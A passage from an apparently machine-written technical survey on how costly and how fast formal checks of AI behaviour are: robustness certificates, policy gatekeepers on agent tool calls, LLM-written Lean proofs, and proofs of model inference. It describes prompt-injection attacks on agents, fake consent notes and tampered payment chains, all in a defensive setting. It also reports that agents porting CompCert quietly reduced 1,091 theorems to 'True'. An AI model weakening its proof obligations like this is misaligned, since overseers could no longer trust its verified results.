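The arithmetic for checking a proof is simple, but there can be a lot of it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. To avoid rounding errors, Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker that uses exact arithmetic. On five questions about the ACAS Xu networks, the existing checker took between 2.6 and 15.1 seconds, and the exact one took between 311 and 2,210 seconds, about 150 times as long. A faster version took 11 to 50 seconds but accepted the proof's lemmas (intermediate results) without checking them.

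Even 37 minutes may be acceptable for a question about ACAS Xu, because the answer applies to a whole region of possible flight situations, while a proof about one photograph usually applies to a single prediction.

Shorter proofs take less time to check. During verification, Marabou stores many lemmas that the final proof doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that trace which lemmas each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. The best method reduced proof size by 37–82% and checking time by 30–88% on average, but the verifier took 7–20% longer.

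A valid proof can still apply to the wrong network if the verifier's version differs from the one that runs. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this by using one representation of the network in Lean for both running it and checking bounds.

### Stable answers can be wrong

None of these certificates shows that a prediction is correct. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, standard smoothing certified 70.1% of the images at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.1% of all images were both certified and classified correctly. One certificate in five was therefore for a wrong prediction. A gatekeeper that required a certificate would have let these errors through and blocked the remaining 30% of images, some of which the network had classified correctly.

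The certificate also covers only the kind of change it specifies. A sticker on a stop sign or a photograph from another angle can change an image by far more than the certified radius. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

### Language models

Researchers have applied smoothing to language models mainly when the models act as classifiers. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa-base, a small language model that sorted news articles into four topics. The attacker could insert a few tokens, which are words or parts of words. Standard smoothing certified 89.3% of articles against one insertion and 14.6% against five. Their fast method certified 70.7% against one and 4.5% against five.

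Free text poses an additional problem because a vote needs answers that can be counted. One solution is to sort the responses into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". The certificate then covers the category but not the wording. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that answer questions about images, and analyses how much the radius shrinks with fewer samples.

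The number of samples matters more for language models because each sample requires a whole response. If a response takes two seconds of processor time, 1,000 samples take 33 minutes and 100,000 take 56 hours. Exact verification is even further from being practical for these models. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and a language model with seven billion parameters is about 90,000 times as large.

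Many attacks on language-model agents also make large changes to the input. Someone who hides instructions in a web page can add a whole paragraph, which a certificate against five inserted tokens doesn't cover. And some small changes, such as inserting "not" into an instruction, should change what the agent does.

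## Policy checks on each tool call of a language-model agent

Developers can check what an agent tries to do even when they can't certify that it will ignore instructions hidden in a web page. Language models act on the outside world through *tool calls*, structured requests that name a program and give it arguments, such as "delete this file" or "pay 50 pounds into this account". A gatekeeper can hold each call until a checker has compared it with a written policy. Even if an attacker fools the model, a call that the policy forbids won't run.

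### From a proposed call to its outcome

Suppose an agent is tidying a user's folder and proposes to delete an old draft. The policy lets it delete only files inside that folder that the user owns and hasn't changed for 30 days, and at most five of them per task. The call then goes through these steps:

1. The checking layer confirms that the call has the right form: the tool exists, and its argument is a single file path.
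2. It reads the file's location, owner and date from the file system, and the number of earlier deletions from its own log.
3. It evaluates the *precondition*, a statement about the arguments and the present state that must be true before the action.
4. If the precondition holds, it runs the deletion. Otherwise it refuses and tells the agent why.
5. It reads the state again and evaluates the *postcondition*, which states what the action should have changed. Here, the draft should be gone and every other file should still be there.

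*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company Ascendr, turns these steps into a certificate in Lean. The *action certificate* contains the call, the states before and after it, and proofs that the precondition held, that the execution led from the first state to the second, and that the postcondition held. The certificates for a whole task form a chain, in which each step must start from the state where the previous one ended. The final state and the last two proofs can exist only after the action, so the gatekeeper has to decide whether to allow the call based on the precondition alone. If the postcondition fails, the gatekeeper can stop the next step, but that doesn't restore a file the call has deleted.

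Whether a payment should be allowed usually also depends on past events, such as whether the customer agreed to it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gatekeeper whose rules can refer to the history of a conversation. A tool's output doesn't count as evidence, so an injected note claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect. Each real confirmation applies to one specific call and works only once. LeanGuard also records a payment before sending it, so if the connection fails and it's unclear whether the money went out, the agent can't simply pay again.

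### Why the check can be fast

A program can check the deletion by comparing a few facts that it can look up. It evaluates the rule directly, so no prover has to search for a proof and the generation time g is close to zero. A rule that the deletion must not break any other program would be much harder to check, because the checker would have to work out which programs might ever need the file. Shell commands raise the same difficulty, since one line can do almost anything to a computer. LeanGuard refuses calls to tools whose effects it can't determine.

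For all other calls, LeanGuard allows the action if and only if

at least one permission holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition holds, and no error occurs.

Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the program evaluating these rules agrees with their mathematical meaning for every possible history. Lean checks the proofs when a developer builds the policy, so this work counts toward G in the formula G/N + c, and each call adds only the time to evaluate the rules. The three policies in one of their tests contain 45 rules for 43 tools and fill 583 lines.

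Because of the last condition, LeanGuard refuses a call when data are missing. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, instead ignores any rule whose evaluation fails, so a broken prohibition would have no effect. To prevent this, Cedar has a validator that checks the rules in advance and can rule out such errors for all requests of the expected form.

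Measured times for checking simple rules are short. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing rules for agents. Evaluating the rules' conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for agents that write code and 1.11 milliseconds for agents that control a simulated body, about 0.01% of the agents' running times of 25.4 and 9.82 seconds. *Cedar* (2024) compares the policy language Cedar with two others on three example applications, and reports that Cedar was 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego. Checking only the rules relevant to a request, instead of all of them, made Cedar another 10 to 18 times faster on average.

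Koomullil's certificates take longer because Lean's kernel rechecks a proof for each one. According to the preprint, each certificate takes less than 100 milliseconds on a laptop, and a full audit of the assumptions behind the proofs takes less than a second. These figures are rough and were not measured under real traffic. The preprint also reports that compiling the whole library of 22 certificate types takes ten seconds, but individual calls don't have to wait for this.

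### Unsafe calls that break no rule

Koomullil tested the preconditions in a small pilot in which an agent based on GPT-5 worked on five file-management tasks with nine tools. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe calls directly into the agent's runs. Some referred to files outside the sandbox (the folder the agent was allowed to use), some deleted recent files or files with the wrong owner, and some made up a series of six deletions when the limit was five. The original plan was to hide malicious instructions in the text the agent read, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of them in a preliminary test, which would have left few unsafe calls for the gatekeeper to check.

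| Gatekeeper | Unsafe calls blocked | Permitted deletions and similar calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| Deny-list of forbidden text patterns | 5 of 18 (28%) | 0 of 6 |
| Preconditions checked in Lean | 12 of 18 (67%) | 0 of 6 |

The Lean-checked system clearly missed the 95% target that Koomullil had set before the test. Its checker made no logical mistake, however, because every call it let through satisfied all the rules for its task. Five of the six missed calls were the first five deletions in the series of six, all within the limit, and the checker stopped the sixth deletion. The remaining missed call moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files deliberately had no condition on their age. Koomullil notes that the proofs show only that the kernel evaluated the conditions correctly, not that they were the right conditions.

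The pilot gives little evidence about false blocks, since a gatekeeper that wrongly refused 39% of permitted calls would still have a 5% chance of allowing all six permitted calls. The Lean-checked system also refused one harmless request to inspect a file outside the sandbox, which Koomullil left out of the count because the request couldn't destroy anything.

A limit of one deletion would have stopped four of the five missed deletions, but it would also have stopped the agent from deleting two old files at the user's request. The five missed deletions were unsafe only because the user had not asked for them, and the state of the file system doesn't show that.

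### Checking who asked for an action

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, therefore examine where each argument of a call came from. The model has to report whether it took an account number, for example, from the user's request, from a trusted source such as a contact list, or from an untrusted one such as an incoming email. Agent-Sentry verifies some of these reports by searching the source for the number. A call then passes through up to three layers:

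1. A classifier trained on earlier runs estimates how likely the call is to be malicious, based on the origins of its arguments and the order of calls. It allows the call below 33% and blocks it from 66% upwards.
2. If the estimate lies in between, a program looks up sensitive arguments in a list of values from earlier harmless runs. It allows the call if the values are known and come from trusted sources.
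3. If the lookup doesn't settle the matter, a second language model, the judge, compares the call with the user's request and decides.

The classifier and the lookup together take less than 10 milliseconds per run, and the judge takes 1.2 seconds per call. An average run contains two calls that need checking, so using the judge every time would add 2.40 seconds. Because only 3.1% of decisions reach the judge, it adds an average of 0.073 seconds per run. If the decisions are independent, about 94% of runs with two calls never involve the judge, and the other 6% wait at least 1.2 seconds. A shopping agent sent 15% of its decisions to the judge because it often takes legitimate values from product pages, which count as untrusted.

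On Sequeira and colleagues' own dataset, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. The judge alone did about as well, with 98.0% and 95.4%, so the main benefit of the other layers was speed. But with a less carefully tuned prompt, the judge allowed only 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked only 75.5% of attacks.

The judge's output is an opinion, not a certificate, and Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can't reliably detect a fake invoice that looks just like a real one. The classifier, which settles 96.1% of decisions, also provides only an estimate. The short average delay is therefore evidence that a good filter can be fast, but it doesn't show how long it would take to certify that an action matches the user's intention.

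Sequeira and colleagues also compared Agent-Sentry with two other defences, Progent and CaMeL, on existing benchmarks. Progent enforces rules about which tools and arguments an agent may use, and CaMeL uses two models to keep the agent's plan separate from untrusted data.

| Defence | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry with trained classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.30 seconds |
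| Agent-Sentry with simple rules instead | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.46 seconds |
| The same, tested on the runs it had learned from | 95.1% | 94.3% | 5.46 seconds |
| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% | 4.26 seconds |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.60 seconds |

Sequeira and colleagues summarize this comparison by combining the trained classifier's 4.30 seconds with the rule-based version's 95.1%, but no single version achieved both. The trained classifier had too few harmless examples in these collections and blocked almost a third of harmless runs.

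Other judges take much less than 1.2 seconds. On eight data-centre graphics processors, *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) measured an average of 0.019 seconds for models that classify a text as safe or unsafe without explaining why. Reasoning at length before classifying raised the time by 171%, and reasoning in one sentence raised it by 35%. In *LPG* (2026), the reasoning models took more than ten times as long as the others. But the accuracy of the faster models changed by up to 7.4 percentage points when the researchers reordered the list of policies, which can't happen with a rule like LeanGuard's. Asking the agent's own model to review its plan has another weakness, because a model that produces an unsafe plan can also produce a justification for it (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 2026).

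### Turning prose into logic

Most policies begin as ordinary text and must be translated into logic before a program can check them. How much this delays a tool call depends on when the translation happens. Sankar and colleagues had a model draft LeanGuard's rules and corrected them by hand before any agent ran. *VeriGuard* (2025) also translates policies in advance. A model writes a program that enforces the policy, along with its preconditions and postconditions, and a verifier checks the program against them. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), the verified program then inspects every action the agent proposes, so no call has to wait for a new translation.

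*VIGIL* (2026) describes a system that translates the rules during the run, once the agent's tools and files are known. The system added 4.38 seconds to an average run, 92.5% of it from a single language-model call to translate the rules. The solver's check took 0.27 seconds. The paper calls four seconds acceptable for coding agents, whose tasks often last several minutes, and suggests storing the translation for reuse. If 100 runs could share one translation, it would add about 0.04 seconds to each, and the solver would account for most of the remaining delay. But a run that involves new tools or new kinds of files may need a new translation.

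A checker that examines free text must have each new text translated, even if the policy's translation is already stored. Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon's Bedrock service, compare a model's answers with a policy such as a company's rules on sick leave. A model must translate each answer before a solver can compare it with the policy. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026), which tests a similar combination of model and solver on a local computer, also identifies the translation call as the main source of overhead.

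This translation can also cause many false blocks. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* reports benchmark results for ARC, a checker of this kind by Bayless and colleagues. When ARC confirmed a statement, it was right more than 99% of the time, but it confirmed only 15.6% of the statements it should have, so a gatekeeper that released only confirmed statements would block about 84% of the acceptable ones. A tool call avoids much of this difficulty because it has a fixed form, so a program can read the amount and the account number without interpreting a sentence.

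Solvers can also check rules before an agent starts. Cedar's developers built a tool that translates its rules into formulas for a solver, and they restricted the language so that the solver can, in principle, always reach an answer. An administrator can use the tool to check whether there is any request that a set of rules would allow.

Even a fast check gives a weaker guarantee if the policy is translated incorrectly into formal rules. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to judge whether LeanGuard's agents had followed the original prose policies. It flagged 6.5% of the conversations in which the agents received feedback, although LeanGuard had approved every call. An audit found that some of the flags were the judge's mistakes, while others concerned requirements missing from the formal rules.

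### The time an agent loses after a refusal

Handling a refusal can take much longer than the check itself, because the model has to produce another response. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five language models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks each. When LeanGuard reported only that a call had not run, the agents often tried the same call again. A model with two billion parameters made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions. When LeanGuard also named the broken rule and gave a hint, blocked calls across all five models fell from 983 to 719.

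Without a gatekeeper, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks but executed at least 33 forbidden calls. With LeanGuard, they executed none, and completed 68.9% of tasks with bare refusals and 70.9% with hints. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% is small enough to be due to chance.

Lean can sometimes correct a refused call without asking the model. If an agent tries to refund an order to the wrong card, a search program can try the original card and prove that the policy allows it. Sankar and colleagues ran such a search on 252 refused calls where a different argument might have helped. It found a permitted alternative for 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds and at most 70. The calls were recorded, so the agents never received the corrections. Because a permitted call may not be what the user wants, the search considers only changes that a separate condition classes as preserving the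 user's intention.

The time for a single check can be a misleading guide to how a gatekeeper affects the length of a whole run. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tested several gatekeepers on retail and airline tasks with a 32-billion-parameter model. Harmless tasks took 333 seconds on average without a gatekeeper, 409 seconds with AgentSpec, and 480 seconds with Agent-C, the paper's own system for enforcing the order of actions. With a gatekeeper that used a second language model, they took 494 seconds and about 17% more graphics memory than with Agent-C. AgentSpec evaluates its rules in milliseconds, so its extra 76 seconds more likely came from additional model responses after refusals, though the paper's figures don't separate the two. When the tasks contained attacks, runs took 25 seconds with AgentSpec and 28 without a gatekeeper.

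A strict policy can also stop an agent from completing most harmless tasks. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but not to change anything. Attacks through direct malicious instructions succeeded in 5.9% of cases, down from 57.9%, but the agents completed only 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75%. The checker made no errors, and most of the lost tasks needed a permission that the agents didn't have. LeanGuard also can't prevent harm from the text of an answer, such as dangerous medical advice, because no tool call takes place.

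### Certificates that pass through several programs

A payment may go through several programs between an agent and a bank, and each can change it. Suppose a gatekeeper approves a payment to "merchant 9", and another program then replaces this name with an account number. An attacker who controls that program could insert a different account. The bank's software will accept the payment if it checks only that the amount is allowed and the request has a valid signature.

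*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) requires every program that handles a payment request to sign a receipt showing what it received, what it passed on and what it changed. If a program replaces a name with an account number, a trusted directory must also sign a statement that the two belong together. The receipts and the original authorisation form the certificate. Before the payment goes out, a checker confirms every signature and independently works out what changed at each step.

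The checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of signed steps. In a prototype with three programs, checking took a median of 4.21 milliseconds, and the whole process, including producing the receipts, took 7.17. Scaling the checking time in proportion gives about 28 milliseconds for a chain of twenty steps, though the true figure is probably lower because the checker examines the original authorisation only once. These times exclude the network, the language model and permanent storage, so a payment that passes between several computers would take longer in practice. The certificate also grows, from about 8 kilobytes for one step to 49 for twenty.

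The prototype prevented harm in all 2,560 simulated attacks and completed all 700 harmless tasks. A version that checked the policy at the start and the exact action at the end, but not the steps in between, let 65.6% of the attacks succeed. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, designed both the attacks and the defence, and the test used no language model. They say the results don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The certificate also can't show that the directory's information is true.

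Some checks have to wait until just before the payment. After the checker has accepted the whole chain, the program that makes the payment confirms again that the policy hasn't changed, that nobody has revoked the authorisation, and that the agent hasn't already used it.

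## Proofs found by language models

A program can look up whether a payment's authorisation is still valid, but no lookup can show that rewritten software still does its job, that a new controller keeps a machine stable, or that a changed network configuration never exposes a private server. Certifying such an action requires a new proof, and the search for it can start only once the AI system has proposed the action. Language models now do much of this searching.

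They work in a loop:

1. The model reads the statement that needs a proof and writes one.
2. The checker accepts the proof, which ends the loop, or returns an error message. The message might report that a lemma with the given name doesn't exist, or that a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones.
3. The model uses the message to repair the proof and submits it again, until the checker accepts a version or the time runs out.

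The generation time g includes the model's writing and every failed attempt. The model usually rereads the whole conversation in each round, so if each round adds 5,000 tokens, it reads a total of 105,000 tokens over six rounds. Before Lean's kernel can check a proof, Lean also has to expand the model's short instructions, such as "simplify this expression", into a complete formal proof. Rejected attempts take up this time too.

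### Certificates for control systems

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested such a loop on control systems. The model must find either a Lyapunov function, which shows that a system settles into its resting state, or a barrier function, which shows that it avoids unsafe states. Some vehicles use barrier functions to correct single commands, but here the function is evidence about how a system behaves from a range of starting states. The benchmark contains 105 systems: 80 from earlier research, 11 harder variants of these and 14 new ones.

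For each system, the search goes as follows:

1. The model proposes a function and, if the system needs one, a rule for choosing control commands.
2. A program turns the proposal into a list of *proof obligations*, mostly inequalities that must hold for every state in some region.
3. A quick test on sample states throws out proposals that clearly fail.
4. SMT solvers, which search for values that make a formula true, look for a counterexample to each obligation for up to 30 seconds. If a solver shows that there is none, the obligation holds. If it finds one, the model has to propose a new function.
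5. If the solvers can't settle an obligation, a language model tries to prove it in Lean, with at most six rounds in 15 minutes. Some obligations go straight to Lean.

The model can make up to five proposals per system, within a total of 40 minutes. A counterexample refutes only the proposed function, so another function may still prove the same system safe.

In one task, the state of the system consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the controller sets two commands, u₀ and u₁, each between −1 and 1. The numbers change at these rates:

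x₁ changes at x₂ + u₀

x₂ changes at −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

The system starts within a distance of 0.6 from the point (0, 0) and must never come within a distance of 1 from the point (2, 2). The model proposed the commands u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), together with the barrier function

W = 1 − x₁² − x₂².

W is positive inside a circle of radius 1, zero on the circle and negative outside it. The proposal works if four statements are true: the commands stay within their limits, W is at least zero at every starting point, W is negative at every unsafe point, and W rises wherever it is zero. The last statement means a system on the circle moves inwards, so it can never get out.

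Solvers quickly proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, which only one of the four solvers could handle here, and that solver ran out of time. In Lean, the first attempt used a lemma name that doesn't exist and the second passed an argument of the wrong kind, but the third succeeded. It starts from the rate at which W changes on the circle:

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

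On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so the first two terms add up to at least 1. The third is at least −0.7, and the last is never negative. W therefore rises at a rate of at least 0.3, which completes the certificate.

Over the whole benchmark, the combination of solvers and Lean did much better than either alone:

| Version | Systems verified |
|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 63 of 105 (60%) |
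| Feedback, solvers only | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Feedback, Lean only | 60 of 105 (57%) |
| Feedback, solvers and Lean | 81 of 105 (77%) |

The version without feedback did better than two of the others because it could use both solvers and Lean. The full system verified 66 of the 80 systems from earlier research, but only 15 of the 25 harder variants and new systems.

Cao and colleagues also compared LLM2Cert with five earlier tools on the 51 systems that at least one of those tools supports. The earlier tools verified 19, but only 11 of those results held under the exact conditions. Some of the tools ignored states near the resting point or tolerated small numerical errors. LLM2Cert verified 40 under the exact conditions.

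### Seconds for solvers, minutes for Lean

Cao and colleagues measured how long the proofs take by proving the same 81 successful proposals again in different ways. A polynomial system has equations that contain only sums and products of its variables.

| Method | Polynomial systems | Average time | Other systems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers only | 41 of 41 | 1.65 seconds | 18 of 40 | 8.30 seconds |
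| Lean only | 30 of 41 | 512 seconds | 34 of 40 | 638 seconds |
| Solvers and Lean | 41 of 41 | 2.49 seconds | 40 of 40 | 239 seconds |

The averages cover only the systems each method verified. The last row is perfect because the comparison uses the proposals that this method had already verified.

These figures include the time the language model spends writing and repairing proofs, so they mostly describe g, and Lean's checking time c may be a small part of them. The solvers are fast, but here they only report that no counterexample exists, so the user has to trust them. Of the 296 obligations behind the 81 certificates, 253 depend on such a report and 43 went to Lean. A gatekeeper that required a Lean proof for every obligation would have verified 64 of the 81 systems and taken eight to eleven minutes for each. Solvers that output a proof, like the one in Sun's system for Linux, could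 partly remove the need to choose between trusting a solver and using Lean.

The experiments used 7.83 million tokens in total. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they cost about $78, including the comparison runs, or just under a dollar for each of the 81 verified systems. The full run took 2.5 hours, but the total proving time was longer because the computers handled many systems at once. For example, the Lean-only comparison finished in 1.4 hours, although the 64 systems it verified took more than ten hours of proving in total.

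Such a certificate covers a whole controller, so the proving time is spread over every command the controller issues. At ten commands a second, 239 seconds of proving averages about 0.3 milliseconds per command over the first day.

### Retries before a deadline

A prover that fails can try again, so the cost of a certificate depends on how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose each attempt takes g seconds to generate and c seconds to check, and succeeds with probability p whatever happened before. Let E be the expected number of attempts. The first attempt always takes place. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the prover is back where it started. Therefore

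E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

If a language model takes time g to generate a certificate, the checker takes time c to check it, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the expected time until the checker accepts a certificate is (g + c)/p. If only k attempts fit before the deadline, the probability that all of them fail and the action goes uncertified is (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model takes g = 2 seconds to generate a proof, the checker takes c = 0.1 seconds to check it, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.6. A certificate then takes 3.5 seconds on average. A 10-second deadline allows four attempts, which leaves 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of actions uncertified. An agent that proposes 1,000 actions a day would have to use its fallback about 26 times. Reducing the uncertified share to below one in a million would require allowing 16 attempts, which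 take up to 33.6 seconds.

Four provers could also attempt each proof at the same time. Each action would then wait 2.1 seconds, with the same 2.6% failure rate. But every action would use 8.4 seconds of processor time, while a single prover that stops at its first success uses 3.4 seconds on average.

A faster checker would hardly help in this example, since even with c = 0 the average time would fall only from 3.5 to 3.3 seconds. If a better model raised p to 0.8, the average would fall to 2.6 seconds and only 0.16% of actions would go uncertified.

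### Hard cases fail repeatedly

These formulas underestimate failures and delay because they treat all actions as equally hard to certify. Suppose 60% of actions are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and 40% are hard, with a 15% chance. A first attempt still succeeds 60% of the time, but most of the actions that fail it are hard, so a second attempt succeeds only 26% of the time. After four attempts, 21% of all actions remain uncertified instead of 2.6%, and the average time without a deadline doubles to 7 seconds. An action that breaks the specification can't be certified, so it uses up every attempt unless the prover finds a counterexample first.

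LLM2Cert's results fit this pattern. The first proposal succeeded for 60% of the 105 systems, so five independent attempts should have left about one system unverified, but 24 remained. Even two independent attempts should have left only 17, and LLM2Cert's later proposals had the advantage of feedback. The 40-minute limit may have ended some searches before the fifth proposal, but more time doesn't always help. The solvers verified 58 of the 81 certificates when Cao and colleagues gave them 30 seconds per obligation, and 59 when they had 15 minutes.

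Useful feedback can raise the chance of success on a hard case. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues took 26 obligations whose first Lean proof had failed and varied the information the model received about the failure. The last column shows the total time, including time on obligations that stayed unproved, divided by the number of successful repairs.

| Feedback to the model | Obligations repaired | Time per successful repair |
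|---|---|---|
| Only that the proof failed | 1 of 26 | 6.3 hours |
| Lean's full error output | 17 of 26 | 12.5 minutes |
| Type and place of the error, remaining goal, matching lemmas | 21 of 26 | 8.4 minutes |

Asking the same model to try again barely helped, even though it averaged 3.6 rounds per obligation. When the deadline is short, a good error message may therefore help a prover more than several extra attempts.

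An agent can also respond to a failed proof by proposing a different action that is easier to certify. This avoids some delays, but it pushes the agent towards actions with simple proofs, which may not be the most useful ones.

### Proofs about whole programs

AI agents have also produced proofs about large programs. CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves what each program does. The first version took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert and many AI agents moved the compiler's core and its proofs from Rocq, another proof assistant, to Lean in about six weeks. The agents proved all 4,908 obligations. Of the expert's 1,071 interactions with them, 88.8% concerned workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction. The comparison with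 three person-years favors the agents, because they could follow an existing proof.

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI working as an agent, to make the finished compiler produce faster programs without losing the correctness proof. In 24 hours of active work on the Lean version, the agent produced 106 variants that passed the full build, including the proofs, or about one every 14 minutes. On the Rocq version it produced 40, or one every 36 minutes. Compared with the original compiler, the best Lean variant cut the running time of 29 test programs by 11.7% and the best Rocq variant by 2.3%. Since each version had only one trial, Wang and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model's skill with Lean.

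Agents don't have to prove the compiler's register allocator correct. The allocator decides which values to keep in registers, the processor's fastest storage. A verified checker examines its result every time the compiler runs, so an agent can change the allocation method without proving anything new about it.

Other projects report similar savings in working time. Slides by the Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describe a proof about the Move programming language's borrow checker, which tests whether programs use references to data safely. The proof took 27 working days with the help of AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. Nobody did the proof without AI, so the size of the saving is also an estimate.

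### Four weeks for the Signal protocol

The largest of these projects concerns the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. One property is that an attacker who steals a device's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Another is that the conversation becomes secure again after a temporary break-in.

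The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, so they also rule out errors that a compiler might have introduced. This required a formal description of what each processor instruction does. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, of which about 1.2 million concern the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million connect it to the machine code. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the total as "over three million" and does not explain the difference.

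The work took four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describes a further test in which the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. Such a proof is conclusive, unlike a failed search.

The four-week figure measures calendar time, not how many processors the agents used. Google declined to disclose the cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a price per proof. The Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code, which gave the team a head start.

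Because the proofs are about machine code, some may need updating when developers change the library or just compile it with different settings. A library in active use changes often, so over the years the work each update takes will matter more than the original four weeks.

### The cost of deciding what to prove

Tom's Hardware quotes the DeepMind researchers' main lesson: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Most of their effort went into specifications. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those 26,000 lines in 130 hours, a little over three working weeks. Reading the proofs at the same speed would take about 16 years of work, but nobody has to read them because Lean's kernel checks them.

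The formula for the average work per action therefore needs another term. If S is the work of writing and reviewing a specification that covers M actions, the average becomes

S/M + G/N + c.

Even if every action needs its own proof, so that N is 1, M can be large. In the compiler experiment, all 106 variants had to meet the same requirement, that a translated program behaves only as its source code allows. LLM2Cert also reuses most of its specification. Cao and colleagues proved once in Lean that conditions like the four in the example guarantee safety. For a new system, a person only needs to supply the equations, the starting states and the unsafe states, and confirm that the equations describe the real machine.

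Many of an agent's tasks don't fit a standing rule. When an agent corrects an error in billing software, a general rule can require that everything else stays the same, but somebody still has to state what the correct bill is. If writing and reviewing such a statement takes 15 minutes, an agent that makes 200 changes a day creates 50 hours of human work a day, which a faster prover would not reduce.

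An AI model could also write the specifications, but it can make mistakes, as the compiler project shows. When Wang and colleagues' agents translated the theorems from Rocq to Lean, they reduced 1,091 of them to the statement "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True" immediately, but such a proof establishes nothing about the compiler. The translated files compiled without errors, and other agents found the problem only when they compared the files with the originals.

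The main work on proofs could begin only after 11 broad rounds of review and repair. Wang and colleagues also ran both compilers on more than 18,000 programs, and the two produced identical intermediate code for every one. All this was possible because there was an original to compare with. An agent that proposes a new action usually has no trusted version of the specification, so a mistake of this kind would be harder to notice.

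Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the leaders of the DeepMind project, opposes letting AI set both the goals and the proofs, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*. He compares it to someone taking an exam they wrote. In the Signal project, models helped draft the specifications, but human experts reviewed every one.

### Are such proofs affordable?

Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that AI can make formal verification practical for real-world systems, after decades in which it was too expensive for most software. Infobae reports that Pushmeet Kohli, another leader of the project, thinks banks and other companies that depend on faultless software could prove some of its properties. The measured costs partly support these views. A proof for a controller used a dollar's worth of tokens, and one for a change to a compiler took a quarter of an hour, far less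 than specialists used to spend on such proofs.

Chaudhuri says in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* that there is "a long distance to go" before the method works for all the world's software. The cost is also undisclosed. The agents worked on compilers and encryption libraries, which have unusually clear requirements that experts had studied for years before the agents started. The agents' speed on these programs may be a poor guide to their speed on an ordinary business application whose owners have never written down exactly what it should do.

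The optimistic view is most convincing for software and controllers that people will use many times under a stable specification, and much less so for a one-time action that may need its own specification. The delay may be acceptable for software changes, which often wait hours for human review anyway. Replacing part of that review with a proof might even save time, but only if reading the specification took less time than reading the code.

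## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an output

A company may test one version of a language model for months before letting it approve payments. If another firm hosts the model, the company can't tell from the replies whether that version is still running. The host could save money by switching to a smaller model or storing the weights less precisely.

A cryptographic proof of inference can rule this out by showing that a model whose weights the host committed to in advance computed this output from this input. The proof certifies only the output's origin, so a gatekeeper would still have to check each payment against a policy.

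Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point to an attack in which a host keeps the advertised number of parameters but chooses weights that let it skip most of the work. The proof is still valid because the committed model did produce the output, so the user also has to know that the commitment belongs to the model somebody tested. If the weights are public, anyone can check this by recomputing a commitment like the one in *Sable* and comparing the two.

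### How the proof works

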